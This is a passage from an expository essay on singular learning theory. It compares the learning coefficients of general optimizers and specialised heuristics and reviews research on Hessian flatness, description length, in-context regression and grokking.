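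| Examples | Optimizer's cost (nats) | Heuristics' cost (nats) | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 111 | 14 | Heuristics |
| 10⁴ | 166 | 92 | Heuristics |
| 10⁶ | 221 | 184 | Heuristics |
| 10⁸ | 276 | 276 | Equal |
| 10¹⁰ | 332 | 368 | Optimizer |

With 10,000 examples, the heuristics get about 10³² times the optimizer's posterior weight, even though they use more parameters (40 against 24) and have a higher learning coefficient (20 against 12). Ranking the solutions by either measure would put the optimizer first, which is wrong whenever there are fewer than 10⁸ examples.

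At n = 10⁴, the λ log n term is 111 nats for the optimizer and 184 for the heuristics, which favours the optimizer by about 74. Steepness adds 55 nats to the optimizer's total and subtracts 92 from the heuristics', so the heuristics are favoured overall by about 74. Each tenfold increase in data adds 28 nats to the optimizer's total and 46 to the heuristics', so the optimizer becomes favoured only after four more tenfold increases.

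The finite-resolution exponent at n = 10⁴ doesn't reveal this either. The slope of the penalty against log n is already 12.0 for the optimizer and 19.8 for the heuristics, close to the limiting values. The slope shows which solution's posterior odds are rising, but the odds themselves depend on the total penalty each solution has accumulated. The optimizer's odds have been rising since about the 150th example, but it accumulated a penalty of 111 nats over the first hundred.

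The crossover point is very sensitive to the curvatures. Changing them from 100 and 0.01 to 10 and 0.1 lowers it to 10,000 examples. If both solutions have the same curvature, the optimizer is ahead from the start.

Rarity alone also can't justify a curvature of 0.01 if the heuristics have to handle every input. Ten heuristics with four weights each that split the inputs evenly would each act on a tenth of them. If they were as sensitive as the optimizer on those inputs, their curvature would be 10, and the optimizer would become the favored solution after about three examples. Splitting the inputs among more and rarer rules would put the heuristics further behind, because their total penalty rises with the number of rules. Curvature grows with the square of sensitivity, so a curvature of 0.01 would require the ten heuristics to be about 32 times less sensitive than the optimizer on the inputs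 they handle. Alternatively, they might cover only rare exceptions, with both solutions sharing some other mechanism for everything else. The example is therefore a better argument that a network will store rare exceptions as separate rules than that it will do without a planner.

### How flat is flat?

A simpler approach is to count flat directions and ignore the rest of the curvature. But Saghir and colleagues note that a trained network's Hessian will almost certainly have full rank, with many eigenvalues (the curvatures along its own perpendicular axes) very small but none exactly zero. A strict count of flat directions would then be zero, so to get a useful number, we have to choose a threshold below which a direction counts as flat.

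The choice of cutoff matters unless there is a clear gap between steep and flat directions. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) examined the full Hessian spectrum of five small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their internal state back in. Each had 4,611 parameters and had learned to remember the latest nonzero signal on each of three channels. The eigenvalues fell smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, with no gap.

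| Threshold, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Flat directions | Share of parameters | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,701 | 36.9% | 2,910 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,684 | 79.9% | 927 |
| 10⁻³ | 4,418 | 95.8% | 193 |
| 10⁻² | 4,565 | 99.0% | 46 |

If we took half the remaining directions as an estimate of λ, we could get anything from 23 to 1,455 for the same network.

Huang and colleagues also report a participation ratio, which needs no threshold. It is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, so k equal eigenvalues give a ratio of k. The average over the five networks was 23.2. The ratio measures how concentrated the curvature is, and the steepest directions dominate it. A network with 24 directions of curvature 100 and 40 of curvature 0.01 would have a participation ratio of 24.0. The 40 shallow directions would barely affect the ratio, though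 they contribute 92 nats at n = 10⁴.

The amount of data can set a less arbitrary threshold, because a direction with h far below 1/n adds almost no penalty. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) describes a measure that counts only eigenvalues of at least 1/(2(n − 1)) if the prior has a standard deviation of 1. If the recurrent networks' loss is read as a log probability, this threshold falls at the 10⁻⁵ row for about 4,600 examples and at the 10⁻⁷ row for about 460,000. The number of directions counted rises from 927 to 2,910, although the network hasn't changed.

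Some comparisons hold when the threshold changes. In image classifiers, Huang and colleagues set the cutoff by how much a small step could change the outputs. At every tolerance they tried, wider networks had a larger share of flat directions, and networks with more classes to tell apart had a smaller share. The comparison between the optimizer and the heuristics, however, depends on the threshold. With a threshold below 0.01, the optimizer has 24 directions above it and the heuristics have 40. With a threshold between 0.01 and 100, the optimizer still has 24 and the heuristics have none.

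An experiment in the same study bears on Bushnaq's doubt about whether free directions line up with individual parameters. One of the memory networks, with 64 hidden units, started making errors at the first round of unit removal. Huang and colleagues then moved its weights along nearly flat directions, towards settings where units had no outgoing weights. After that, they could remove 53 of the 64 units, leaving about 5% of the parameters, and the network still performed the task perfectly. Counting removable units in the original network would have missed nearly all of this redundancy.

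Moving along flat directions can also change how a network works. The original networks stored the eight possible memories as eight stable states. After an unsteered walk, one network still gave the right outputs, but its internal activity kept drifting within eight separate regions. So the low-loss volume around a solution may contain networks that work by different mechanisms.

### Counting features instead of weights

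In 2022, CallumMcDougall, Avery and Bushnaq, in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, worked out what the Hessian's eigenvalues measure. This was the mathematics that Bushnaq had summarised in his reply to Vendrov. A feature, in this account, is the way a network's output on each input responds to a small change in one weight. For a network with one output, squared-error loss and a perfect fit, the argument goes as follows:

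1. A small change to the weights changes the output by the sum of the features, each multiplied by the change in its weight.
2. The excess loss is half the average square of that change in output.
3. The Hessian entry for two weights is therefore the average, over inputs, of the product of their two features.
4. Its eigenvectors are combinations of features that don't overlap, and each eigenvalue is the average square of one combination. An eigenvalue of zero means that there are fewer independent features than weights.

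Suppose two features each have an average square of 1. If they are uncorrelated, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1. If they are identical, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and we can raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing the predictions. If their correlation is 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. Both directions are then used under a strict count, but the penalty for the second is only 0.05 nats after ten examples and grows to 4.6 nats after a million.

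This adds size and overlap to the counting argument, which treats a weight as either used or unused. A feature of size 10 on every input gives a curvature of 100. If the same feature is active on only one input in 10,000, the curvature is 0.01. A weight used only by a specialised rule can therefore count as almost unused, at least until there is enough data.

In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Hebbar (2022) considered the direction in parameter space that changes the network's output for each training input. When these directions are linearly dependent, the set of equally good solutions has more dimensions. Hebbar argued that the dependence usually arises because the network discards information that distinguishes training inputs, particularly in early layers or through a ReLU.

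The sensitivities of a network's outputs to its weights form a table with a row for each training input and a column for each weight. Hebbar's account concerns dependence between rows, and the feature account concerns dependence between columns. The table's rank is the same whether we count independent rows or independent columns, so a network with one output and 1,000 training examples can have at most 1,000 directions that aren't flat. If it has 10,000 weights and fits the data perfectly, at least 9,000 directions are flat, whatever algorithm it has learned. Flat directions of the training loss can therefore result from a shortage of data as well as from the simplicity of the solution.

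The feature account also depends on the perfect fit. When Huang and colleagues checked four of their memory networks, the ordinary task loss had several hundred directions of negative curvature, so training had stopped short of a minimum. For their eigenvalue counts, they instead used the squared difference from the trained network's own outputs, a loss that network minimizes by construction.

The forum post *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* says that many people once hoped to use the Hessian to tell how well a network generalises, but that the idea has mostly gone out of fashion. In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues used the mathematics for another purpose, proposing the Interaction Basis, a way of rewriting a network's internals so that the description doesn't change under reparameterisations that exploit linear dependence. They expected such a description to be easier to interpret.

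### Learning capacity and effective dimension

Statisticians had been looking for a data-dependent count long before this. Saghir and colleagues mention an "effective parameter count" that David MacKay used in 1991, and later work that applied effective dimension to deep networks. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, took the idea from physics. They treated the number of examples as the inverse of a temperature and defined a learning capacity by analogy with heat capacity:

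C = −n² dU/dn

U is the expected loss on the next example. If U falls towards its minimum as λ/n, then C = λ, so learning capacity is another quantity that approaches the learning coefficient as data accumulates. For K parameters with a bell-curve prior, LaMont and Wiggins found

C = K / (2(1 + n₀/n)²)

where n₀ is the number of observations that would carry as much information as the prior. Differentiating the cost ½ log(1 + nh) twice gives the same formula with n₀ = 1/h. For the shallow heuristics n₀ is 100, so their learning capacity is 5 at 100 examples and 19.6 at 10,000.

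LaMont and Wiggins also tried a singular model, a mixture of two chemical species with different transition rates. Its three parameters are the two rates and the proportion of each species. With 100 observations of an even mixture, the learning capacity was 1.5, half the number of parameters. When only one species was present, it was 0.61, close to the 0.5 of a one-parameter model.

Their most surprising case is a model whose parameters can take only whole-number values. Once there is enough data to tell neighbouring values apart, more data can't narrow the parameters down further, so the learning capacity drops to zero. Computers also store weights in discrete steps. If the steps in the crossover example were 0.001 wide and the best values lay on the grid, the optimizer's penalty would level off at about 188 nats and the heuristics' at about 313. The order would reverse at roughly 1.2 million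 examples instead of 100 million. In the large-data limit, every needed weight adds the same penalty, so counting needed weights gives the right order again, as in the narrow-teacher theorem.

Chen and colleagues measured learning capacity in ordinary trained networks. For each dataset size they trained 100 networks, recorded the loss on held-out data, and estimated how fast it fell as n grew. With 50,000 images, a digit classifier with 78,902 weights had a learning capacity of 609, and a network for colour photographs with 298,542 weights had one of 5,805. Across all the networks they tested on real data, learning capacity was between 0.04% and 1.9% of the number of weights, compared with 50% for a regular model. It also depended on the task, falling from 1,117 to 70 for the same digit-classifier architecture as they made a synthetic task easier.

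These numbers are good evidence that the raw parameter count greatly overstates effective dimension, but they are rough. The estimate of 609 has an uncertainty of 560. The numbers also come from the learning curves of networks trained in the usual way, so they equal λ only if such training behaves like a Bayesian learner. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the lower learning capacity, but the rank correlation between learning capacity and test loss was only 0.40 on digits, 0.22 on photographs and −0.03 in language models.

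More recent work mostly estimates λ directly, by sampling settings near a trained solution and averaging their excess loss. Finite resolution affects this method too. The estimator of Lau and colleagues uses a tempered posterior, in which n/log n takes the place of n, and a penalty of strength γ keeps the samples close to the solution. For a weight with curvature h, the expected estimate works out as

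½ × (nh/log n) / (nh/log n + γ)

In the crossover example with n = 10⁴ and γ = 1, the estimates are 12.0 for the optimizer and 18.3 for the heuristics, reasonably close to the true 12 and 20. With γ = 100, they are 12.0 and 2.0. The stronger penalty hides the shallow directions and reverses the order of the two estimates, so an estimate of λ is hard to interpret without knowing which n and γ were used.

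## Does a shorter program have a lower learning coefficient?

The case for general optimizers starts from the fact that a search procedure can be a shorter program than a list of everything it would do. For this to imply a low learning coefficient λ, the short program has to become a network that needs few parameters, and that network has to have a low λ. Either step can fail. A short program may need a network with many parameters, and the quartic heuristics showed that a solution that needs few parameters can have a higher λ than one that needs more.

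The description length of a behaviour, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A very short program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be about as long as the list of results. The length depends on the programming language, but switching languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, enough to write an interpreter for the old language in the new one.

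Description length ignores running time. Vendrov's extreme example is a program that sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. He thought this was probably the shortest sorting program, but in practice it would never finish on a list of 50 items.

### Free bits

The counting argument works almost exactly as stated for one kind of learner. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) describes a Bayesian learner that treats every string of T bits as a program and gives all the strings the same prior probability. If a program needs only C bits, the remaining T − C bits can take any value, so the program gets at least 2^(−C) of the prior. The learner therefore favors short programs without having that preference built in. With T = 40, a planner that needs 24 bits can be written as 65,536 different strings, while a collection of heuristics that needs all 40 bits can be written as only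 one.

*K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* points out that having many different programs can also increase a function's share. For example, 1,024 different 30-bit programs together have the same share as one 20-bit program. Description length doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the shortest program.

Bushnaq's learner can't be run, since some programs never stop, so he also considers a version with limits on memory and time. Its total error is at most that of any program that fits within the limits, plus that program's description length. The shuffling program no longer helps, and neither does a planner that takes too many steps.

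### A matrix with no shorter description

Vladimir Nesov made a similar argument about neural networks in a comment on Vendrov's post. He wrote that behaviours with short descriptions fill more of the parameter space, so training tends to find them. Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3 was, given its 175 billion parameters. Nesov replied that he meant short compared with the alternatives, and that such a description could still take 500 gigabytes.

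Nesov pictured the parameter space divided into regions, one for each behaviour, with larger regions for simpler behaviours. He also noted that this picture would fail if every parameter setting counted as its own behaviour, because all the regions would then be the same size.

Vendrov's counterexample was a model whose only parameters are the entries of an N × N matrix. In general, the shortest description of such a model's behaviour is the matrix itself. Vendrov granted that some simpler behaviours, those of non-invertible matrices, might each take up more volume in parameter space. But a random matrix is almost certainly invertible, so he thought the pressure towards short descriptions would be negligible.

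Suppose a model multiplies its input by a 100 × 100 matrix, and the loss is the squared error. If the inputs vary in every direction, the loss is quadratic in all 10,000 entries, so λ is 5,000 whatever the correct matrix is. It is the same for the identity matrix, which takes a few words to describe, as for a matrix of random 16-bit numbers, which takes 160,000 bits.

Less data doesn't give the identity matrix a lower learning coefficient than other solutions either. If the training inputs span only 50 of the 100 dimensions, many matrices fit perfectly, but all of them have λ = 2,500. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior would not favor the identity over the others.

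Replacing the matrix with a product of two matrices makes λ lower when the correct matrix has low rank. In the linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, λ is 37.5 if the correct output is always zero and 50 if the correct matrix is invertible. But low rank is only one of the ways a matrix can have a short description. The identity matrix has a much shorter description than a random invertible matrix, yet λ is 50 for both.

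### Programs as points in a smooth space

Programs are discrete, whereas λ needs parameters that vary continuously. Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, bridged the gap with Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. At each step, the machine looks at the current symbol and its own internal state, then consults a table that tells it which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move. The table is the program. The construction goes as follows:

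1. Replace each entry in the table with a probability distribution over the possible entries.
2. Simulate the machine, drawing a fresh sample from the distribution every time it looks up an entry.
3. Stop after a fixed number of steps and record the probability of each final state.
4. Compute the loss by comparing these probabilities with the correct answers.

Ordinary programs are the corners of this space, where every probability is 0 or 1. With N symbols and M states, the table has MN rows, each with M + N adjustable probabilities. A machine with four symbols and six states therefore has 24 rows and 240 parameters.

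Suppose a correct program uses only some of the symbols and states. The simulator never reads the rows for the others, so they can contain anything. If the program uses R rows, the codimension is at most R(M + N). Clift and colleagues conclude that

λ ≤ ½ (M + N) c

where c is the smallest number of rows that any correct program uses. In the example, a program with six rows gives a limit of 30, while one that uses all 24 gives 120. This is the counting argument again, with unread rows in place of unused weights.

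The factor of ½ assumes that the loss near a correct program rises with the square of the chance of an error. Murfet and Troiani ensure this by mixing in a small chance of a random answer. Without it, the loss near a program that never makes mistakes would rise in proportion to the chance of an error, and λ would be twice as large. This doubling would affect every correct program equally, so it can't change their order.

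The theorem gives only an upper bound on λ. If a problem has a short solution, it has a solution with a low λ, but longer solutions may have a low λ too. For example, a shorter program with an upper bound of 30 and a longer one with an upper bound of 120 could have true values of 25 and 10, in which case the longer program would be more degenerate. The λ in the theorem is also the lowest of any solution to the problem, and the solution with the lowest λ may not be the shortest program. Clift and colleagues describe λ as the more refined measure because it depends on how a program uses each symbol and state as well as on how many it uses.

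They also estimated λ for two problems. The easier one is to check whether a string contains the letter A. Its machine has two states and 30 parameters, and the estimates ranged from 3.2 to 8.1, depending on string length and sampling temperature. The harder one is to check whether a string has as many A's as B's. The solution they describe uses six states to cross off one A and one B at a time. The machine for this problem has 240 parameters, but the estimates were only 3.9 to 4.4. These rough estimates came from short sampling runs, so they are weak evidence that the two λs are so close. They do show how far λ might be below the bound, which is 120 for a program that uses the whole table of the larger machine.

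Clift and colleagues suggest changing λ deliberately by changing the language, for instance by adding built-in subroutines to the simulator. A new language can add only a fixed number of bits to a program's description length, which matters less as data accumulates. But the free energy multiplies a change in λ by log n, so the effect of that change grows with the data. A simulator with a built-in route finder could therefore give planners a lasting advantage they wouldn't have without it.

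### Same output, different λ

Murfet and Troiani relate the shape of the loss to what happens when the simulator misreads the program. For each table entry and each input, they count the occasions on which a single misreading would make the answer wrong. These counts determine the Hessian of H, the average squared chance of a wrong answer, which behaves like the excess loss up to constant factors. If gᵢ(x) is the count for entry i on input x, then

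∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2 × the average of gᵢ(x) gⱼ(x) over inputs

If a single misreading of an entry never matters, the entry has a count of zero on every input, so it contributes nothing to the Hessian. To find what it adds to λ, we have to look at patterns of two or more misreadings.

The simplest example has one symbol, which the simulator misreads with probability e on each lookup. Program A looks up the symbol once and gives a wrong answer if the simulator misreads it. Program B looks it up three times and takes a majority vote.

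- Program A is wrong with probability e. The excess loss behaves like e², so λ = 1/2.
- Program B is wrong only if it misreads the symbol at least twice, which has probability 3e² − 2e³. The excess loss behaves like 9e⁴, so λ = 1/4.

When e is 0.01, program A is wrong 1% of the time and program B 0.03% of the time. When e is zero, both are always right, so they have the same loss on every dataset and comparing their outputs can't distinguish them. The Bayesian learner still can, because its posterior also covers nearby settings with small errors. With a uniform prior on e between 0 and 1 and H as the excess loss, the region around program B gets about 19 times as much posterior weight as the region around program A after a million examples.

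Murfet first described this effect in *Simple versus Short*, a 2024 forum post. He proved that λ is at most 1/(s + 2) for a symbol on which the program tolerates s misreadings, so the bound for program B is 1/3. The later bound, 1/(2(s + 1)), gives 1/4, which is the exact value.

A longer program can therefore have a lower λ than a shorter one. Suppose a program has 40 symbols, each of which the simulator can misread in one way, and the loss is quadratic in all 40 error rates. Its λ is 20. A second program runs the same 40 symbols three times and takes a vote, using ten more symbols that have no protection against errors. The 40 protected symbols add at most 10 to its λ and the other ten add at most 5, so the second program is more degenerate, with a λ of at most 15, even though it is 25% longer.

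The protection is worthwhile only if the original program is long enough. With ten original symbols instead of 40, the same voting code could raise λ from 5 to as much as 7.5. The vote also triples the running time, which neither λ nor description length measures.

Murfet wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether neural network training prefers programs that correct their own errors. He suggested looking at "backup heads", attention heads in a transformer that take over when another head stops working.

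### One-off costs and costs that grow with data

Each symbol that a program uses can add to both λ and description length. Specifying the program takes a fixed number of bits, however many examples follow. But refining a continuous parameter takes more bits as data arrives, because every new example justifies a little more precision. Over n examples, this adds up to about λ log n.

For example, suppose two programs fit the data equally well, but one takes 100 more bits to specify and has a λ lower by 5. The extra bits reduce the longer program's log posterior weight by 69 nats, whatever the number of examples n. Its lower λ adds 5 log n nats, which offsets the reduction at n = 2²⁰, or about a million examples. Until then, the shorter program gets more posterior weight.

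In a regular model, a short description corresponds to low free energy. Recording each parameter as precisely as the data justifies takes about ½ log n nats, which is the BIC penalty per parameter. When a commenter objected that Bayesian statistics is well understood as a preference for short descriptions, Murfet pointed out this link but replied that neural networks aren't regular, and that intuitions from regular models had often misled people about them.

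One-off penalties can still be large enough to decide a comparison. Murfet and Troiani expect some of the terms that λ leaves out to play a significant role when the learner searches for programs, and they call λ a starting point for the theory. If weights can take only discrete values, the penalty for refinement eventually stops growing.

### Errors on new kinds of input

The standard results about λ assume that every example comes independently from the same distribution. They don't tell us what happens when a network trained on one maze meets a different one. The theory of description length has no such restriction, so Bushnaq derived a bound of the same kind for a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are the parameter settings of a neural network. For any setting w* and any tolerance ε, the learner's total error on N yes-or-no questions satisfies

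total error ≤ C(w*, ε) + Nε + total error of w*

We measure errors in bits, so giving the right answer a probability of 1/2 is an error of one bit, and giving it 1/4 is an error of two. C(w*, ε) takes the place of description length. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the parameter space where the model's log-probabilities are within ε of those at w* on every possible input. For example, a share of one in 1,024 gives C = 10.

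The proof is short:

1. The learner's total error is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the whole sequence of answers. This is an average over all parameter settings, weighted by the prior.
2. Discard every setting except those that agree with w* to within ε. This can only lower the average.
3. Each remaining setting gives the sequence at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* gives it.
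4. Taking logarithms leaves the error of w*, plus Nε, plus the cost C of being in the right part of the parameter space.

No step uses the distribution of the inputs, so they can change at any time.

In the maze example, the planner fills 10⁻²⁴ of the parameter space, so C is about 80 bits if we treat its windows as the settings that agree with it to within ε. A ten-turn list fills 10⁻¹⁰ of the space, so its C is about 33 bits. After training on the ten-turn maze, the learner gives the list 10¹⁴ times the weight of the planner, so it does badly at first in new mazes. Suppose the list gives each correct turn half the probability that the planner does. Each turn then halves the odds in favour of the list, so the planner outweighs it after about 47 turns, and the total loss this causes stays within the bound.

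The bound limits how much error the learner makes before it finds a planner, provided someone keeps supplying the right answers. It doesn't guarantee that the learner has found one when training ends. If it hasn't, a network with frozen weights would keep using the list.

C plays the same role as the low-loss volume V(ε), but its condition is stricter. V(ε) includes settings with low average loss over the training distribution, whereas C counts only settings that match w* on every input. When w* predicts perfectly, C should be larger than −log₂ V(ε), because any setting that matches w* everywhere also has a low average loss. The volume behind C is therefore smaller, which gives a higher number of bits. Bushnaq instead guesses that C would tend to be smaller than −log₂ V(ε).

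Bushnaq leaves open whether C grows like λ′ log₂(1/ε) for some number λ′ similar to λ. In a regular model, the log-probabilities change in proportion to the weights, so each of the d windows narrows in proportion to ε, and λ′ = d. This is twice λ, because the tolerance in V(ε) applies to the loss, which is quadratic in the weights. For singular networks, Bushnaq asks whether the sampling methods that estimate λ could estimate C too.

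He also asks whether a short program always has a low C in a neural network, up to a constant that depends on the architecture. He thinks this is generally false, because his definition of a network includes families of polynomials, which have little in common with programming languages. It might hold for networks that can imitate a general-purpose computer, such as transformers that write out their reasoning. But he had trouble proving it even for those, because it's hard to stop unused parameters from interfering with the computation at some of their values. His attempts kept producing a bound on C that multiplied the program's length by some factor above 1. If that factor were 2, a 24-bit planner could have a C as high as 48 bits plus the constant, and the bound would no longer guarantee it an advantage over heuristics with a C of 40 bits.

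## What has been measured when general and specialised solutions compete?

The optimizer with λ = 12 and the heuristics with λ = 20 are made-up examples, but researchers have estimated λ in small trained networks where two solutions compete. Usually one solution is a general method and the other relies on memorised training data, but in one case both are compact rules.

### How to estimate λ

The estimator of Lau and colleagues lets a trained network's weights wander and records how much the loss rises. In a degenerate basin the weights can wander a long way at little cost, so the average rise is small. The procedure is:

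1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Take a small step downhill on a random batch of examples, with the loss multiplied by n/log n.
3. Pull the weights slightly back towards the starting point, with strength γ.
4. Add a little random noise to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, ignore the early rounds, and average the loss over the rest.
6. Subtract the loss at the starting point and multiply by n/log n.

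Statisticians call this Langevin sampling. The noise keeps the weights from settling at the bottom of the basin and makes them visit each setting with a frequency that falls exponentially as its loss rises.

The last step gives λ because of the volume law. If the volume of settings with excess loss below K grows like K^λ, then the volume with excess loss close to K grows like K^(λ−1). The sampler weights each setting by e^(−bK), where b is n/log n. The average excess loss is then λ/b, and multiplying by b gives λ.

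With a million examples, b is about 72,400. On average, the loss would rise by 0.00017 nats around the optimizer and 0.00028 around the heuristics, so the sampler has to detect a difference of about a ten-thousandth of a nat. Each round takes about as much compute as one ordinary training step, which makes the method practical for large networks.

### How far can we trust the estimates?

The best check of learning coefficient estimates uses deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients Aoyagi worked out in 2024. Lau and colleagues describe them as the most realistic networks with known true values. The estimates by Lau and colleagues agreed closely with those values for networks of up to 100 million parameters. They also agreed when the researchers started from a solution found by SGD, and so used the same examples for training and for estimating λ.

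Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, ran a similar check on a smaller scale, using linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of r units. The exact λ is r(200 − r)/2, which rises from 99.5 for one hidden unit to 5,000 for 100. The estimates followed a curve of the right shape, but its two main coefficients were 13% and 14% too low.

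Lakkapragada's estimates were further off in another test, which fitted polynomials of degree up to about 1,000 to 500 data points. A polynomial of degree d has d + 1 coefficients and is a regular model, so λ should be (d + 1)/2 as long as there are more data points than coefficients. The estimates were lower than the theory predicts, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower interval. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval makes the model singular, because two different polynomials could agree everywhere on that interval.

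That explanation can't be right, since two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients. Finite resolution is a better explanation. If the inputs are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the average square of x¹⁰⁰ is about 3 × 10⁻⁶³. Changing its coefficient has almost no effect on the loss, so the coefficient is effectively free during sampling, although it adds 1/2 to the exact λ.

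The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) found that estimates for a single trained network varied by orders of magnitude when they changed only γ and the size of the sampling steps. They concluded that estimates are hard to compare with theoretical values, and that anyone comparing two estimates must keep the settings fixed.

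We don't know the true λ of an ordinary network, so we can't calibrate estimates against it. Lau and colleagues make this point about the image classifier ResNet18 and recommend comparing estimates only between networks that are identical except for the factor under study. We can therefore learn little from an estimate of 300 for one network alone. If a second network of the same kind has an estimate of 200 under the same settings, that is some evidence that the second network is more degenerate.

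### A general solution that doesn't last

The experiment that comes closest to comparing a general method with a specialised one is by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters to work out a linear rule from examples. Each sequence contained 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and an output equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The eight weights, together called a "task", stayed the same throughout a sequence, and the transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it.

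In training, the tasks came from a fixed list of M. Carroll and colleagues varied M from 1 to 32,768, and also trained a transformer on an unlimited supply of new tasks. There are two good ways to make the predictions:

- Ridge regression finds the weights that best fit the examples so far, with a penalty that keeps them small. It works for any task, whether or not the task was on the list.
- The specialised method memorises the list. It checks how well each listed task fits the examples so far and averages the tasks, giving far more influence to those that fit well.

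For example, suppose each task is a single number, the slope of a line, and the list contains only the slopes 1 and 3. The first example has input 1 and output 2.6. With the noise level Carroll and colleagues used, ridge regression estimates the slope at 2.31 and the specialised method at almost exactly 3. If the true slope is 3, the specialised method is almost exactly right after one example. If the true slope is 2.6, which isn't on the list, ridge regression gets closer as examples are added, while the specialised method stays at 3.

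On the training tasks, the specialised method has the lowest possible expected loss for any finite number of tasks M. Its advantage over the general method shrinks as M grows, because a large random sample of tasks approximates the distribution it was drawn from.

At intermediate values of M, the transformers first behaved like ridge regression and then moved towards the specialised method. Their loss on new tasks fell, then rose again as training continued. Panwar and colleagues had noticed this in 2024. To study it in more detail, Carroll and colleagues gave every transformer the same 512 sequences, from a task that appeared on every list, and traced the path its predictions took during training. These paths bent more towards ridge regression as M approached the point where fully trained transformers keep behaving like ridge regression.

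The paper explains the change from ridge regression to the competing solution as a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. Ridge regression is simpler but slightly less accurate, so it does well early and loses out later. The paper also estimates the learning coefficient λ for the competing solutions and reports that the results support this explanation.

A general solution that appears and then fades might also be explained without λ. Carroll and colleagues discuss two such explanations, which other researchers proposed for a similar effect in classification. The network may learn the general method faster, or the general method may be more accurate at first for rare classes, until the network has seen enough examples of a class for memorising to work better. The evidence here is also limited to predictions, and a transformer that predicts like ridge regression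 may not be computing it internally.

Counting parameters would favour memorising the tasks when there are few of them and ridge regression when there are many, which fits the broad pattern. The specialised method has to store eight numbers for each task, so it stores 8 when M is 1, 512 when M is 64, and 262,144 when M is 32,768. The last figure is about a tenth of the transformer's parameter count. Ridge regression stores no tasks, but it needs some parameters to solve the regression.

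But counting parameters would not have predicted the switch, because the number each method needs doesn't change during training. A preference for fewer parameters therefore can't explain why the transformer switches away from ridge regression after learning it, whereas the specialised method's lower loss can. This is a problem for using the counting argument to predict which solution training will end with, since a model can learn a compact general solution and later replace it.

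### Networks that generalise late

Grokking is roughly the reverse. A network fits its training data perfectly early in training but does badly on new data until much later, when it suddenly improves. The standard example is addition modulo a prime number p, where the sum starts again from zero on reaching p, so 50 + 10 gives 7 when p = 53.

Cullen and colleagues trained networks on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums for p = 53. In their main experiment, each network had 106 inputs, 1,024 hidden units that square their weighted input, and 53 outputs, with 162,816 weights in total. They repeated training with 100 random seeds. The estimated λ rose and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved, while accuracy on the training sums hardly changed. They saw similar patterns with other primes, network widths and training settings.

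We would expect this if training moved from a less degenerate memorising solution to a more degenerate general one. The estimates used only the training sums, so the fall in λ was not just another measure of the improvement on new sums.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these point the other way. For the memorising stage, they assume that the hidden weights stay at their random starting values and only the output weights fit the data. With 1,024 hidden units this gives a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100. For a typical general solution that uses all K hidden units, they get

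λ = K(3p − 1)/2

which comes to 80,896. At the same width, then, the general solution has the higher λ.

The two formulas cover different sets of parameters. The memorising one leaves out the 108,544 hidden weights, which could add to λ if allowed to vary. The other formula is too high for this network because it counts 161,792 independent directions, while the loss can constrain at most 148,877 numbers (53 outputs for each of 2,809 sums). Where λ is half the Hessian rank, it can't exceed about 74,400, and the limit is lower if we measure the loss only on the training sums.

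Cullen and colleagues allow that a general solution could also use fewer distinct units. Each unit in use adds 79 to λ. If idle units added nothing, a solution using 343 units or fewer would have a λ below the upper limit for memorising. The formulas are therefore compatible with the measured fall in λ but don't predict it.

Another of their results fits the counting argument less well. When they trained networks of different widths on the same task, the final estimate of λ rose in proportion to the width, even though every network generalised. They concluded that a wide network's solution is not just a narrow network's solution with redundant units added. If they are right, the general solution spreads across the available units instead of leaving most of them unused. Some of the rise could still come from unused units, since keeping them inactive also adds to λ.

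Cullen and colleagues also compared λ with a simpler measure, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The two rose and fell together until the network had generalised. After that, λ kept falling while the sum rose. They take this as evidence that curvature alone does not capture all of a solution's complexity.

The early agreement between the estimate and the sum of the eigenvalues may come from the sampler's settings. The sampler used a multiplier of 30 instead of n/log n, which would be about 160 for the training set, and set γ to 5. With these settings, a direction of low curvature h adds about 3h to the estimate. If nearly all directions have low curvature, the estimate is about three times the sum of the eigenvalues, whatever the exact λ is. A steep direction adds at most 1/2 to the estimate but its full curvature to the sum, so the two measures can diverge once some directions become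 steep. The fall in the estimate during grokking could therefore partly reflect a fall in curvature.

Lakkapragada tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on the same task, with the same prime and the same share of the sums, 168 grokked. Among those, the time from memorising to generalising showed the expected trend with the change in free energy, but with wide scatter. In a second test, on 60 very small networks that learn in several distinct stages, the direction of the trend depended on the method used to detect the stages, so the result was inconclusive.

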